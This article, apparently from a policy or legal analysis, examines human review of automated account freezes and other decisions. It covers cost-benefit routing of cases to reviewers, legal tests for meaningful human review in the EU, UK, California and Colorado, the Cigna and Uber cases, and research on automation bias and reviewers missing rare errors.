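Reviewers never see the 691 wrong freezes that the model was confident about. A customer who travels abroad, buys a new phone and pays a large hotel bill may look exactly like someone whose account was stolen. If the model puts the probability of fraud at 97%, her case never reaches a person who could call her.

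Confident errors become more common when new cases differ from the ones the model learned from. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this with models that classify satellite images. On familiar images, setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions made the rest more accurate. This improvement gradually disappeared as the images became less familiar, and for the most overconfident models, setting those predictions aside made the rest less accurate. Payments are a different task, but fraudsters deliberately change their methods, so fraud models are also likely to face unfamiliar cases.

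In the Pix simulation, Zeimarani and colleagues gradually degraded the fraud model until it gave the maximum score to huge numbers of honest payments. Their routing rule sent payments with fairly high scores to analysts and automatically blocked those with the highest scores. With the normal model, about 400 honest transfers were refused in 20 days, most of them by analysts. With the worst model, the rule blocked about 423,000 and sent no alerts to analysts. The researchers estimated that the total cost was nearly eight times what fraud victims stood to lose, so the bank would have done better to let every payment through.

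A company therefore needs some ways of sending cases to people that don't depend on the model's confidence. The method in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) switches to a cautious fallback when a case lies outside the range on which the model's confidence was checked. Deng leaves a range of scores to analysts if there is too little recent evidence about it. The company can also have people review a random sample of confident decisions. A cap on how many accounts the software may freeze in an hour would limit the damage from a sudden failure like the simulated one.

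### Routing by expected benefit

Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to priority, because a doubtful €3 payment matters less than a fairly confident freeze. A better rule compares what a review is likely to achieve with what it costs. Review a decision when

*e* × *H* × *r* > *K*

where *e* is the probability that the decision is wrong, *H* is the harm a correction would prevent, *r* is the probability that the reviewer catches the error, and *K* is the cost of the review.

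An average freeze at the example company has a 10% chance of being wrong. If correcting a wrong freeze prevents €200 of harm to the customer and the company together, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, the expected benefit of reviewing a freeze is 0.10 × €200 × 0.80 = €16. The review costs €10, so it is worthwhile.

When the freezes are split by confidence, most are no longer worth reviewing under the rule. Reviewing a doubtful freeze has an expected benefit of €48, but reviewing a confident one has an expected benefit of only €8, which is €2 less than it costs. Under the rule, people would therefore review only the doubtful fifth, where 192 reviewers would correct 829 wrong freezes a day. Reviewing the rest would take another 768 reviewers and correct another 553 a day. Those 553 customers might reasonably object to their accounts staying frozen because of a €2 shortfall per review.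 The rule also can't override a customer's legal right to human review.

An ordinary decline isn't worth reviewing, because with a 5% error rate and the €5 loss used earlier, a two-minute review costs €1 and has an expected benefit of €0.20. But if the payment was a deposit on a flat and the customer stands to lose €200, the expected benefit rises to €8. The company could look for such cases by type of recipient and amount, without reviewing declines in general.

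The simple formula leaves out the harm reviewers sometimes do by unfreezing an account that a thief controls. If each such mistake costs €500 and reviewers make it in 1% of correct freezes, the benefit of reviewing an average freeze falls by €4.50, to €11.50. At 2% the benefit falls to €7, and the review is no longer worth spending €10 on. A company should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy, as *READY or Not* recommends, or at least state the accuracy it has assumed.

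When the team doesn't have time for every case worth reviewing, the company should rank the cases by benefit per minute of review. Reviewing the doubtful freeze yields €2.40 a minute and reviewing the flat deposit yields €4, so the deposit comes first even though the freeze has the larger total benefit. Delays also do harm, so the best choice depends on how long the queue is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes this in its model. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also allows for reviewers becoming less accurate as they tire.

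In the Pix simulation, when there were plenty of analysts, a rule that ignored the queue worked better than one that sent them fewer cases as the queue grew. The first rule also blocked the most suspicious payments without review. With six analysts, victims lost 12% of the money at stake under the first rule and 22% under the second. With three analysts, the losses were almost the same, at 32% and 31%, because most of the first rule's alerts expired before anyone read them.

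Improving the model can achieve more than either rule. Halving the error rate for freezes would spare 864 people a day from a wrong freeze, slightly more than the 829 whose freezes the 192 reviewers correct afterwards. The law firm DLA Piper similarly argues in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) that a company should reconsider the design or use of a system that often needs manual intervention to avoid harm.

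### Holds, confirmations and partial limits

In fraud cases, even a well-chosen review can come too late. If a 20-minute review starts after the transfer, the money will usually have left the account before the review ends. Zeimarani and colleagues describe a Brazilian case in which criminals moved 863,000 reais from five victims through four layers of accounts in under five hours. The first accounts passed the money on two to four minutes after receiving it. In 2025, Brazil's official recovery process returned only 9% of the money in the fraud claims that banks accepted.

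The software therefore has to act before a person is available, but it can put a payment on a short hold, as Pix allows, instead of approving it or freezing the account. The company has to decide what happens if nobody reviews the case in time. A backlog helps thieves if unreviewed payments go through, and hurts honest customers if they stay blocked. For account freezes at the example company, each extra hour of delay adds a total of 1,728 hours to the time that customers whose accounts were wrongly frozen that day go without their money.

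A hold can also give the customer time to reconsider, without a reviewer. According to Electronic Payments International, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) proposed in April 2026 a one-hour delay on transfers above 10,000 rupees (about $108), during which the customer could cancel. Payments to merchants would have been exempt. The RBI was responding to a type of fraud in which victims make the payment themselves. Reported cases reached 2.8 million in 2025, with losses of over 229 billion rupees, according to Outlook Business' *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Delay for Transactions Above ₹10,000 to Fight Digital Fraud*.

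By November the RBI had dropped the mandatory delay, according to reports cited in Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). The new draft would give customers a "Stop Switch" that immediately blocks outgoing payments. Customers could also name a trusted person, who would have one hour to approve any transfer above a limit the customer chooses. The rules would start on 1 July 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly* (2026).

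The trusted person can catch some scams that ordinary customer confirmation misses. A code sent to the customer's phone takes seconds and stops a thief who has only the card details. It does little when a fraudster has persuaded the customer to pay, because she will confirm the payment herself. Someone who hasn't spoken to the fraudster is more likely to notice the scam.

A company can also take a step that it can later undo. In Brazil, the bank receiving a suspicious Pix transfer can block the money for up to 72 hours while it investigates. In simulations without any checks before payment, these temporary blocks saved 15% of the victims' money, and the official recovery process saved another 6.5%. The remaining 78.5% was lost, so a block by the receiving bank is a useful backup but a poor replacement for stopping the payment.

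Finally, the company can limit an account without freezing it. Brazil caps transfers from personal accounts at 1,000 reais between 8 pm and 6 am unless the customer has raised the limit. The example company might let a suspicious account spend €100 a day, which is enough for food and a train ticket but limits what a thief could take. If this cut the harm from a wrong decision from €200 to €100, the expected benefit of reviewing an average case would fall from €16 to €8, and the company could leave more of these cases to the software. A customer whose rent is due would still need an exception, such as permission to pay a landlord she has paid before.

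## What the law accepts as a real human review

Sending a freeze to an employee may not count as human review under the law. In their 2017 guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Later tests in Europe and the US differ in detail, but most include some version of these conditions.

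The tests apply at different moments. In the EU, the UK and California, the test is what an employee did before the decision took effect. If she really assessed the case, the decision was not automated and the special rules don't apply. Colorado's definition applies after the decision, once a customer has asked for a review and the company has to provide one. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mainly about design. It requires the makers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them, and a lender could comply without having anyone read each refusal.

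### The tests compared

The most detailed list of conditions is the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026. EU institutions can use it to assess their own oversight. It does not bind companies, and the EDPS did not design it as a formal test of compliance. California's regulations set three conditions for human involvement. Colorado's act defines meaningful human review in four parts. *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*, from the law firm Lathrop GPM, lists them.

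| Test | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | Actual assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPS checklist | Task description states the power to override | Expertise in the field, training on known failures | Reasons in plain language, confidence scores | Maximum workload per shift, no other tasks | Overrides recorded and analysed |
| UK (ICO's guidance on AI) | Power to go against the output | Competence to do so | All available input data | No set minimum | Active, not a token gesture |
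| California | Power to make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | No set minimum | Reviews and analyses both |
| EU AI Act | Can disregard, override or reverse the output | Understands the system's abilities and limits | Can interpret the output correctly | No set minimum | Not required for every decision |
| Colorado's act | Can approve, modify or override | Trained | Relevant primary evidence, and the output's purpose, limits and main factors | No set minimum | Does not default to the output |

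The Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on the same question in March 2025. Its draft guidance required assessors to have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and to use it when a case warrants it, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Giving an employee an "override" button would therefore not be enough if they never used it in cases that warranted it.

Unlike the others, UK law (under the new Article 22A) requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means the automated evaluation of someone's behaviour or characteristics. A fraud score is profiling, so if it makes up most of what the example company's reviewer sees, the company will find it harder to argue that a person decided.

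The tests also differ in how far a reviewer must look beyond the machine's output. Suppose the reviewer of a freeze sees only a score of 910 and the words "suspected account takeover". If she understands what the score means, she meets part of what the AI Act requires. She would fail California's test, which also requires her to analyse other information relevant to the decision. In Colorado she would have to consider primary evidence, such as the payments themselves or the customer's explanation of them.

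Both the AI Act and the EDPS checklist mention automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of this bias. The checklist is more practical and includes training on the bias, rotating staff between tasks, and periodically testing how they decide without the system's help.

Some of the checklist's items would be expensive at high volume. It recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal or other serious effects, such as the withdrawal of funds. If the example company had two people independently review every account freeze, it would need 1,920 reviewers a day instead of 960. The checklist also recommends giving staff the authority to halt the whole system when they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal, which would cost much less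 and may be more valuable. A reviewer who notices that every customer with a certain new phone is losing access to their account could then stop the freezes instead of lifting them one at a time.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Time is the easiest condition to cut, and apart from the EDPS checklist, the tests in the table contain little on it. A review can meet the conditions on authority and competence and still take about a second.

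In March 2023, the American news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that were not on an approved list. According to former employees, a doctor then signed off the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

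Cigna disputed this account. It said the software sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the checks did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Patients could still receive an unexpected bill.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 rejections take about 100 hours. At that pace, one reviewer at the example company could get through a day's 17,280 freezes in under six hours, whereas reviewing each for 20 minutes takes 960 people. The doctors were qualified and could presumably have approved a claim, but according to ProPublica, they didn't look at the claims. Their reviews would fail California's test, which requires analysis, and Colorado's, because the doctors defaulted to the output.

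However, neither test governed the case. The patients who sued relied on their health plans and on other law. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed some claims in one proposed class action and allowed others to proceed. A ruling at that stage decides whether the patients have described a valid legal claim, not whether Cigna's doctors did what the patients allege.

### The Uber fine

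Uber's case is simpler in one respect, because the regulator found that there was no human review. It began in 2020, when the French human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), an account of the case by the CNIL, the French data protection authority, explains that the Dutch authority took charge because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands.

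Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored how drivers behaved and how passengers rated them. It temporarily suspended drivers it flagged for fraud, including those who appeared to take detours to raise the fare or to accept trips they didn't intend to complete. Low ratings could also lead to temporary suspension and, according to the Dutch authority, sometimes to permanent removal.

On 21 August 2026 the authority announced a fine of €824,990,000. It found that Uber had made these decisions without any human intervention, and that they significantly affected drivers, who could earn nothing through the platform while their accounts were blocked. It also found that Uber had not adequately told drivers about the automated decisions. The authority says Uber has since stopped the conduct.

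Uber rejected the findings and appealed. Sterling (2026), in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported its main arguments. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and did not become permanent without a human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations of any kind. It also said its policies let drivers dispute a suspension. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

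The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of those 126 people, but that count covers only one ground for deactivation in one year and appears to leave out temporary suspensions. The authority has not published a total, so outsiders can't yet tell how many people the conduct affected. It calculated the fine from turnover rather than from the number of people affected. By PPC Land's calculation, the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of roughly €44.5 billion. The legal maximum is 4%.

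The argument that suspensions were brief matters more to payment companies. If the example company freezes an account and an employee checks it within the hour, software alone still made the decision to freeze it. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at Uber's decisions first. On that reasoning, a later check does not make the freeze a human decision.

That would not necessarily make the freeze unlawful. The company could rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as necessity for the contract or a law on fraud prevention, and the later check could be one of its safeguards. It might also argue that an hour without access is too short to count as a significant effect. The published accounts of the Uber decision give no minimum length for a suspension, so that argument remains open.

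The parties also disagree about whether a person ever reviewed the permanent removals. If the appeal reaches that question, much may depend on what Uber can show from files that are now four to eight years old.

The fine is large enough to get other companies' attention, but it may be reduced or annulled. Uber is still contesting Dutch fines from 2023 and 2024 that arose from the same complaint. Across Europe, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines has been annulled or is under challenge, according to an analysis that PPC Land cites. Even if the courts uphold the decision, it will not establish how much human review is enough, because the authority found none to assess. Separately, the Swiss digital-rights group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers.

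### How Colorado's reviewers must work

Colorado sets out how a review should proceed in more detail than the other jurisdictions. Its Department of Law published draft rules in August 2026, revised them in October and adopted a final round of changes on 19 November. The section on human review was Rule 7.7 in the first draft and Rule 8.7 in the second.

The rules had been adopted but were not yet final on 3 December, according to Staney (2026) in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruitment newsletter. A court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has also put the state's enforcement of the act on hold until two weeks after the judge rules.

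In its August draft, the Colorado Department of Law said that, whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Under the draft, reviewers also need enough knowledge of the subject to match the seriousness of the outcome, and they must be free from steering by upper management and from retaliation. A target such as "lift no more than 3% of freezes" would be hard to reconcile with that independence.

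The draft also had the reviewer choose a type of review that could change the outcome. If the customer's request suggested a malfunction, the reviewer might have the system corrected and the decision rerun. If the system lacked important information or the case was unusual, the reviewer would normally look at the customer's own evidence.

In one example in the draft, a landlord did not renew a tenant's lease because of recorded violations of the rental agreement. An investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them, but the software didn't have that information. The reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence, because checking the software would only produce the same result from the same incomplete record.

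Another example demands less of the reviewer. A shopper applies for a store credit card and the software refuses her. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the card's threshold, and the review ends there. This is efficient, and reasonable if she has no evidence to offer. But a right to this kind of review offers little to someone who objects to the threshold itself or has a good explanation for the low score. It also fits poorly with the act's requirement that the reviewer consider relevant primary evidence.

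### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

A company in Colorado has to provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft listed seven factors for judging this, none of them decisive on its own:

- the type of review required
- the size of the harm
- whether the outcome can be reversed
- the value of reviewing the available primary evidence
- the company's size and capacity
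- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

The company bore the burden of proof and had to meet it with specific evidence. A bank that refused reviews because they are expensive would have to show what a review costs, how many reviewers it has and why it can't find more.

The draft presumed that review was commercially reasonable if the harm was a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", such as the loss of housing. The company could rebut this presumption by showing that review was technically or financially impossible, or could not change the outcome. An account freeze that leaves someone unable to pay rent might come close to such a harm, but a company that can lift the freeze the same day will say that it is reversible.

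Suppose the example company freezes a Colorado customer's account over an unpaid fee that she has already paid. (A freeze for suspected fraud probably falls outside the act.) The review costs €10 and could prevent €200 of harm. The customer's receipt is valuable evidence, and the company is large, so it would have great difficulty showing that the review is unreasonable. A small lender with two employees would have a much better case if an applicant disputed a €20 difference in her credit limit.

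The word "marginal" favours customers. Reviewing 17,280 requests in a day at €10 each would cost a company €172,800, but the marginal cost of the next review is still €10 if the company can hire enough people. The last factor favours companies, since one that has trained few reviewers can point to the shortage. The draft did not explain what to do when the company caused the shortage, although a regulator would probably give that excuse little weight.

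The department has revised the rules twice since August, so a company should check the factors, the burden of proof and the presumption against the adopted text before relying on them. The August draft and Staney's summary of the adopted rules give the same deadlines. The company must confirm receipt of a request within 10 days and complete the review within 45. The draft also required companies to suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible". For a customer without access to her money, this would matter more than either deadline, because she could otherwise wait 45 days for rent money.

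### Whether AI may help the reviewer

The August draft prohibited automated decision-making technology from assisting in the human review, and according to Staney, AI "may not assist" under the adopted rules either. No other test in the table has such a ban. The EDPS checklist even includes showing staff a confidence score and a plain-language summary of the system's reasoning.

The ban applies to reviews that customers request. It does not stop a company from giving software to the employees who make the original decisions. It also cannot mean that the reviewer is barred from seeing the original output, because she needs to understand what the system considered to judge whether it went wrong.

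The difficult cases lie in between. The August draft stated the ban in one sentence and gave no examples of assistance. Using software to fetch a customer's last 50 payments seems harmless, but picking out the ten most suspicious ones is already part of the judgement, and drafting a recommendation is most of it. A cautious company will let its reviewers search and sort the file but will switch off anything that scores, ranks or recommends.

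There is good reason for the ban, because a second model that uses the same data as the first may repeat its mistake, and the reviewer would then have two results wrongly marking the customer as a thief. But a complete ban also rules out independent tools that could show her evidence she would have missed, for instance that the "new" phone had been on the customer's account for a year.

Reviewing without software support also takes longer. If the company receives 1,000 requests a day and each review takes 30 minutes instead of 20, it needs 83 reviewers instead of 56. The company might then argue that the added cost makes some reviews commercially unreasonable, so a rule meant to protect customers could leave a few of them without a review.

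### Objections from both sides

Business groups think Colorado's rules demand too much. Crenshaw, for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued that the October rule on human review was more prescriptive than the act, which he said requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. His account omits three of the four parts of the act's definition, which, according to Lathrop GPM, also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, avoid defaulting to the output and have enough information to understand it. His objection is stronger against details that go beyond all four parts, such as the ban on AI assistance.

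The Chamber also objected to the timetable and asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties, or failing that, a grace period or staged dates. The department had offered only a statement in a cover letter that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw correctly replied that such a statement doesn't bind future enforcement. He also pointed out that the department had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. Technology and banking groups raised similar concerns about timing and about conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

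Consumer groups think the rules leave companies too many loopholes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called the October draft a positive step, but EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of its provisions would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. This criticism could easily apply to the commercial limit, since the company that would have to pay for a review is also the first to judge whether the review is reasonable.

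In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asked for decision-specific reasons and for records of what reviewers considered. This seems the most useful of the proposals because it would help both customers, who can't see whether anyone read their files, and honest companies, which can't show that someone did unless they kept a record at the time.

### Records that prove a review took place

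For each review, the August draft required the company to keep a record of:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and training
- the times of the review
- the primary evidence available, including anything the customer sent
- the reviewer's access to the system's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors
- whether the reviewer approved, changed or overrode the output
- a written justification.

The third item covers the evidence that was available, which may be more than the reviewer read. A company can address this by logging which documents she opened and for how long. A good record of a lifted freeze might show that she opened the case at 10:02, looked at the last month's payments, phoned the customer at 10:09, matched the hotel bill to a flight booked in March, and lifted the freeze at 10:21. A record showing that she spent one second on the case and entered "confirmed, high score" is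 evidence against the company.

Colorado's rules make similar evidence important before anyone asks for a review. Under the passages Staney quotes from the adopted text, a score or recommendation about a person is presumed to have influenced the decision if the company reviewed it before or during the decision. The presumption no longer requires the output to agree with the outcome. This change addresses the Chamber's complaint that the rule penalised accurate reviewers, but the presumption also covers decisions by an employee who saw the score and disagreed with it.

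To rebut the presumption, a company can point to evidence that the employee examined the case independently and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. It can also point to decisions that went against the output. In the rules' hiring example, a manager who studies work samples and interviews every candidate can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of that review, but one who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot.

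Individual records are easy to fill in after the fact, so totals are a useful check on them. The EDPS checklist includes recording and analysing every override, measuring operators' average reaction time, and documenting how often they agree with each other. At the example company, one freeze in ten is wrong, so reviewers who caught 80% of these errors would lift about 1,380 freezes a day. If the logs showed 20, either the freezes were far more accurate than the company believed or the reviewers were confirming almost everything. An auditor can't tell which from the override rate alone, but can use it to decide where to investigate.

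Staffing figures are harder to misrepresent. If the example company says that people review all 17,280 daily freezes for 20 minutes each, its payroll should show 960 reviewers at work. If it shows only 96, the reviews could have averaged at most two minutes each.

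## How well reviewers catch a machine's mistakes

A reviewer can spend 20 minutes on a freeze, keep a complete record and still confirm a wrong decision. The protection customers get from human review therefore depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong decisions that reviewers notice and correct. The earlier calculations for the example company assumed a catch rate of 80%. Results from experiments on people who check machines vary so much that a company can't safely use a figure from someone else's study.

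Reviewers can accept a machine's decisions too readily (automation bias) or reject its advice even when it is better than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). At the example company, automation bias would leave honest customers without their money, and algorithm aversion would return stolen accounts to the thieves.

### Experiments in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group worked alone. A second saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality,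 and a third saw those of a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women, while those who used the generic model favoured men. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

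Yet neither model had much influence on participants' choices. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpreted this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Human review let some of the model's discrimination through and lost much of its accuracy.

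*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which 528 members of the public picked candidates for 16 jobs from equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Without AI, or with neutral AI, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one group, they picked that group up to 90% of the time. Because the candidates were equally qualified, no single recommendation looked wrong, and the bias was visible only across many of them. A reviewer who sees account freezes one at a time has the same difficulty detecting bias.

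*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm made better decisions on loan applications together than either did alone. The four conditions gave evaluators limited or rich information, with or without the algorithm's reasons. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the gain came from a small number of well-chosen corrections, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Seeing the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with it, but helped them notice when those reasons contradicted each other. They turned away fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more of the risky ones.

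The evidence from everyday lending is more mixed. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers at a Chinese small-business lender approved in 2024. An AI system recommended whether to lend and on what terms, and an officer then met the applicant online for about 30 minutes before deciding. The loans made an average profit of 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's recommendations. But the officers' decisions made 43% of the loans less valuable to the company. The comparison depends on assumptions about how borrowers would have behaved under the AI's terms, and profit is only a rough guide to whether a decision was right for the applicant.

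The officers added more when their notes contained something the AI lacked, such as a family's willingness to help with repayments. They added less when the borrower came from their home town. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) similarly found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists performed better with information about the patient's context, while AI predictions made no difference on average. This suggests that the example company's reviewers will achieve most by phoning the customer, and much less by rereading the data the model has already scored.

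### Automation bias and time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured automation bias by having medical experts estimate the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample before and after seeing an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the side the AI was on. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times, which gives an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). This rate understates how often the experts gave in to bad advice, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right.

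Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. In the Chinese lending data, officers' contribution to profit was lower by 0.23% of the loan amount during the busiest hours, enough to cancel their average contribution of 0.21%.

Experts doing their normal work seem to defer to machines less than the public does. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own jobs, while five of the nine used online crowdworkers with no stake in the result. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a randomised trial at a selective college, where showing admissions staff a more favourable score hardly changed an applicant's chances. But staff who ignore a score also ignore it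 when it is right, so their independence doesn't guarantee that they catch a high share of the machine's mistakes.

### Why people miss rare mistakes

Psychologists have found that people searching for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, miss it more often when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

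People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute this mainly to people demanding stronger evidence before they report a target. People may also stop searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays and attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention.

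A reviewer at the example company handles 18 freezes a day, of which about 16 are correct. She could confirm every one without reading it and be right 90% of the time. If a better model cut the error rate to 1%, she would see a wrong freeze about once every five or six working days. Fewer customers would suffer, but each remaining mistake would reach a reviewer used to clicking "confirm". Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to stay attentive as AI improves, so a person working with a very good system can get worse results than one working with a mediocre system.

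The size of the effect may not carry over to freezes, because judging a freeze is a different task from spotting a gun in a suitcase. The effect also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which it appeared only when participants learned after each case whether they had been right. Fraud reviewers get lopsided feedback, because companies learn more about the fraud they miss than about the honest customers they block. This probably makes reviewers more reluctant to lift freezes. In a mammography task, exaggerated feedback about missed cancers reversed the effect, which is a reason to tell reviewers which freezes they wrongly confirmed.

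### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws and guidance documents and reports that most research suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them. People often override algorithms in the wrong cases, and explanations can make them trust bad advice more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green also notes that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, yet ask the same staff to find the algorithm's errors.

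The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that a safeguard that doesn't work still makes a system look safe, so agencies adopt flawed algorithms and blame frontline staff when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that an algorithm that needs frequent overrides should be improved or abandoned.

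The public's preference for human involvement adds to this risk. In a survey experiment, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), adding a human decision-maker made people 27 percentage points more likely to choose a job profile, a larger increase than from a right of appeal, an opt-out or a bias audit. An employer can therefore benefit from promising human involvement even if its reviewers catch no mistakes.

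Green would keep people involved, but before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it suits the decision and show by experiment that staff can oversee it. The experiments would start with laypeople in a laboratory and move on to practitioners. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the system. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. If the algorithm was untrustworthy, people alone would make the decisions that need a lot of discretion.

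The lending studies are a good answer to the first flaw, because they show that people can improve on an algorithm when they have information it lacks and disagree with it selectively. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many algorithmic errors. Approving a system in advance also doesn't help the customer whose case is an exception. A fraud model could pass every test and still freeze her account by mistake, and someone has to look at her evidence to discover the error.

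The second flaw is harder to answer, because even excellent reviewers can make a system that nobody should use look respectable. This matters more for police facial recognition than for card fraud checks, which few people want to abolish. The two sides hold similar views on what to do next. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* accepts that oversight sometimes works and often fails, and concludes that the law should require testing it. A private company has no elected body to approve its plans, but it can still measure how many of the machine's mistakes its reviewers catch before relying on them.

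### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Reviewers could judge each case before seeing the software's score. Green considers this promising, citing experiments in which people did better after committing to a preliminary decision. It is only a partial remedy, since the pathology experts had also given their own estimates first. It is also hard to apply to account freezes, because a reviewer who receives one already knows what the software decided. The company could hide the decision by mixing in accounts that the software had left open, but this would require extra reviews.

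**Showing reviewers evidence instead of a verdict** has good but indirect support. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt claims met the requirements for a court judgment against someone who had not responded. An assistant that cited the relevant evidence raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by over 25%. Errors about one requirement, the balance of the debt, fell by 62%. This suggests that reviewers benefit from material they can check, such as a list of the phones used on the account. It doesn't show that evidence works better than a verdict, because the comparison was with unassisted reviewers. Colorado's ban on AI assistance could rule out such a tool for reviews that customers request.

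If two reviewers each catch 70% of wrong freezes and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3) and catch 91%. Real reviewers will catch fewer, because the same misleading file can fool both. If either can lift a freeze, they will also unfreeze nearly twice as many thieves' accounts as one reviewer would. The experimental evidence is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a second searcher reduced the rare-target effect and another in which it did not. A second reviewer doubles the cost, so the company should use one only where a mistake would be especially harmful.

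**Caseload limits.** The pathology and lending results support avoiding rushes, but they don't identify a safe number of cases per day. A minimum time per case offers limited protection, because forcing people to wait before answering didn't eliminate the rare-target effect. Incentives don't replace rest either, since the harm associated with busy hours and holidays grew when the Chinese lender began judging its officers on loan quality.

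Planting cases with known answers can help people find rare targets. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Students found a larger share of the Ts in these displays when 50 more displays with feedback were added, either in a block or spread through the task. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a second experiment, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Planting cases of travelling customers whose accounts were wrongly frozen may therefore do little to help reviewers spot the same mistake when a customer has a new phone.

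Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags to train and monitor screeners. To keep its reviewers alert this way, the example company would need 3,456 planted cases a day and another 192 reviewers, at the students' ratio of one planted case to five real ones. Measuring the catch rate alone takes far fewer planted cases.

### A test with 200 planted errors

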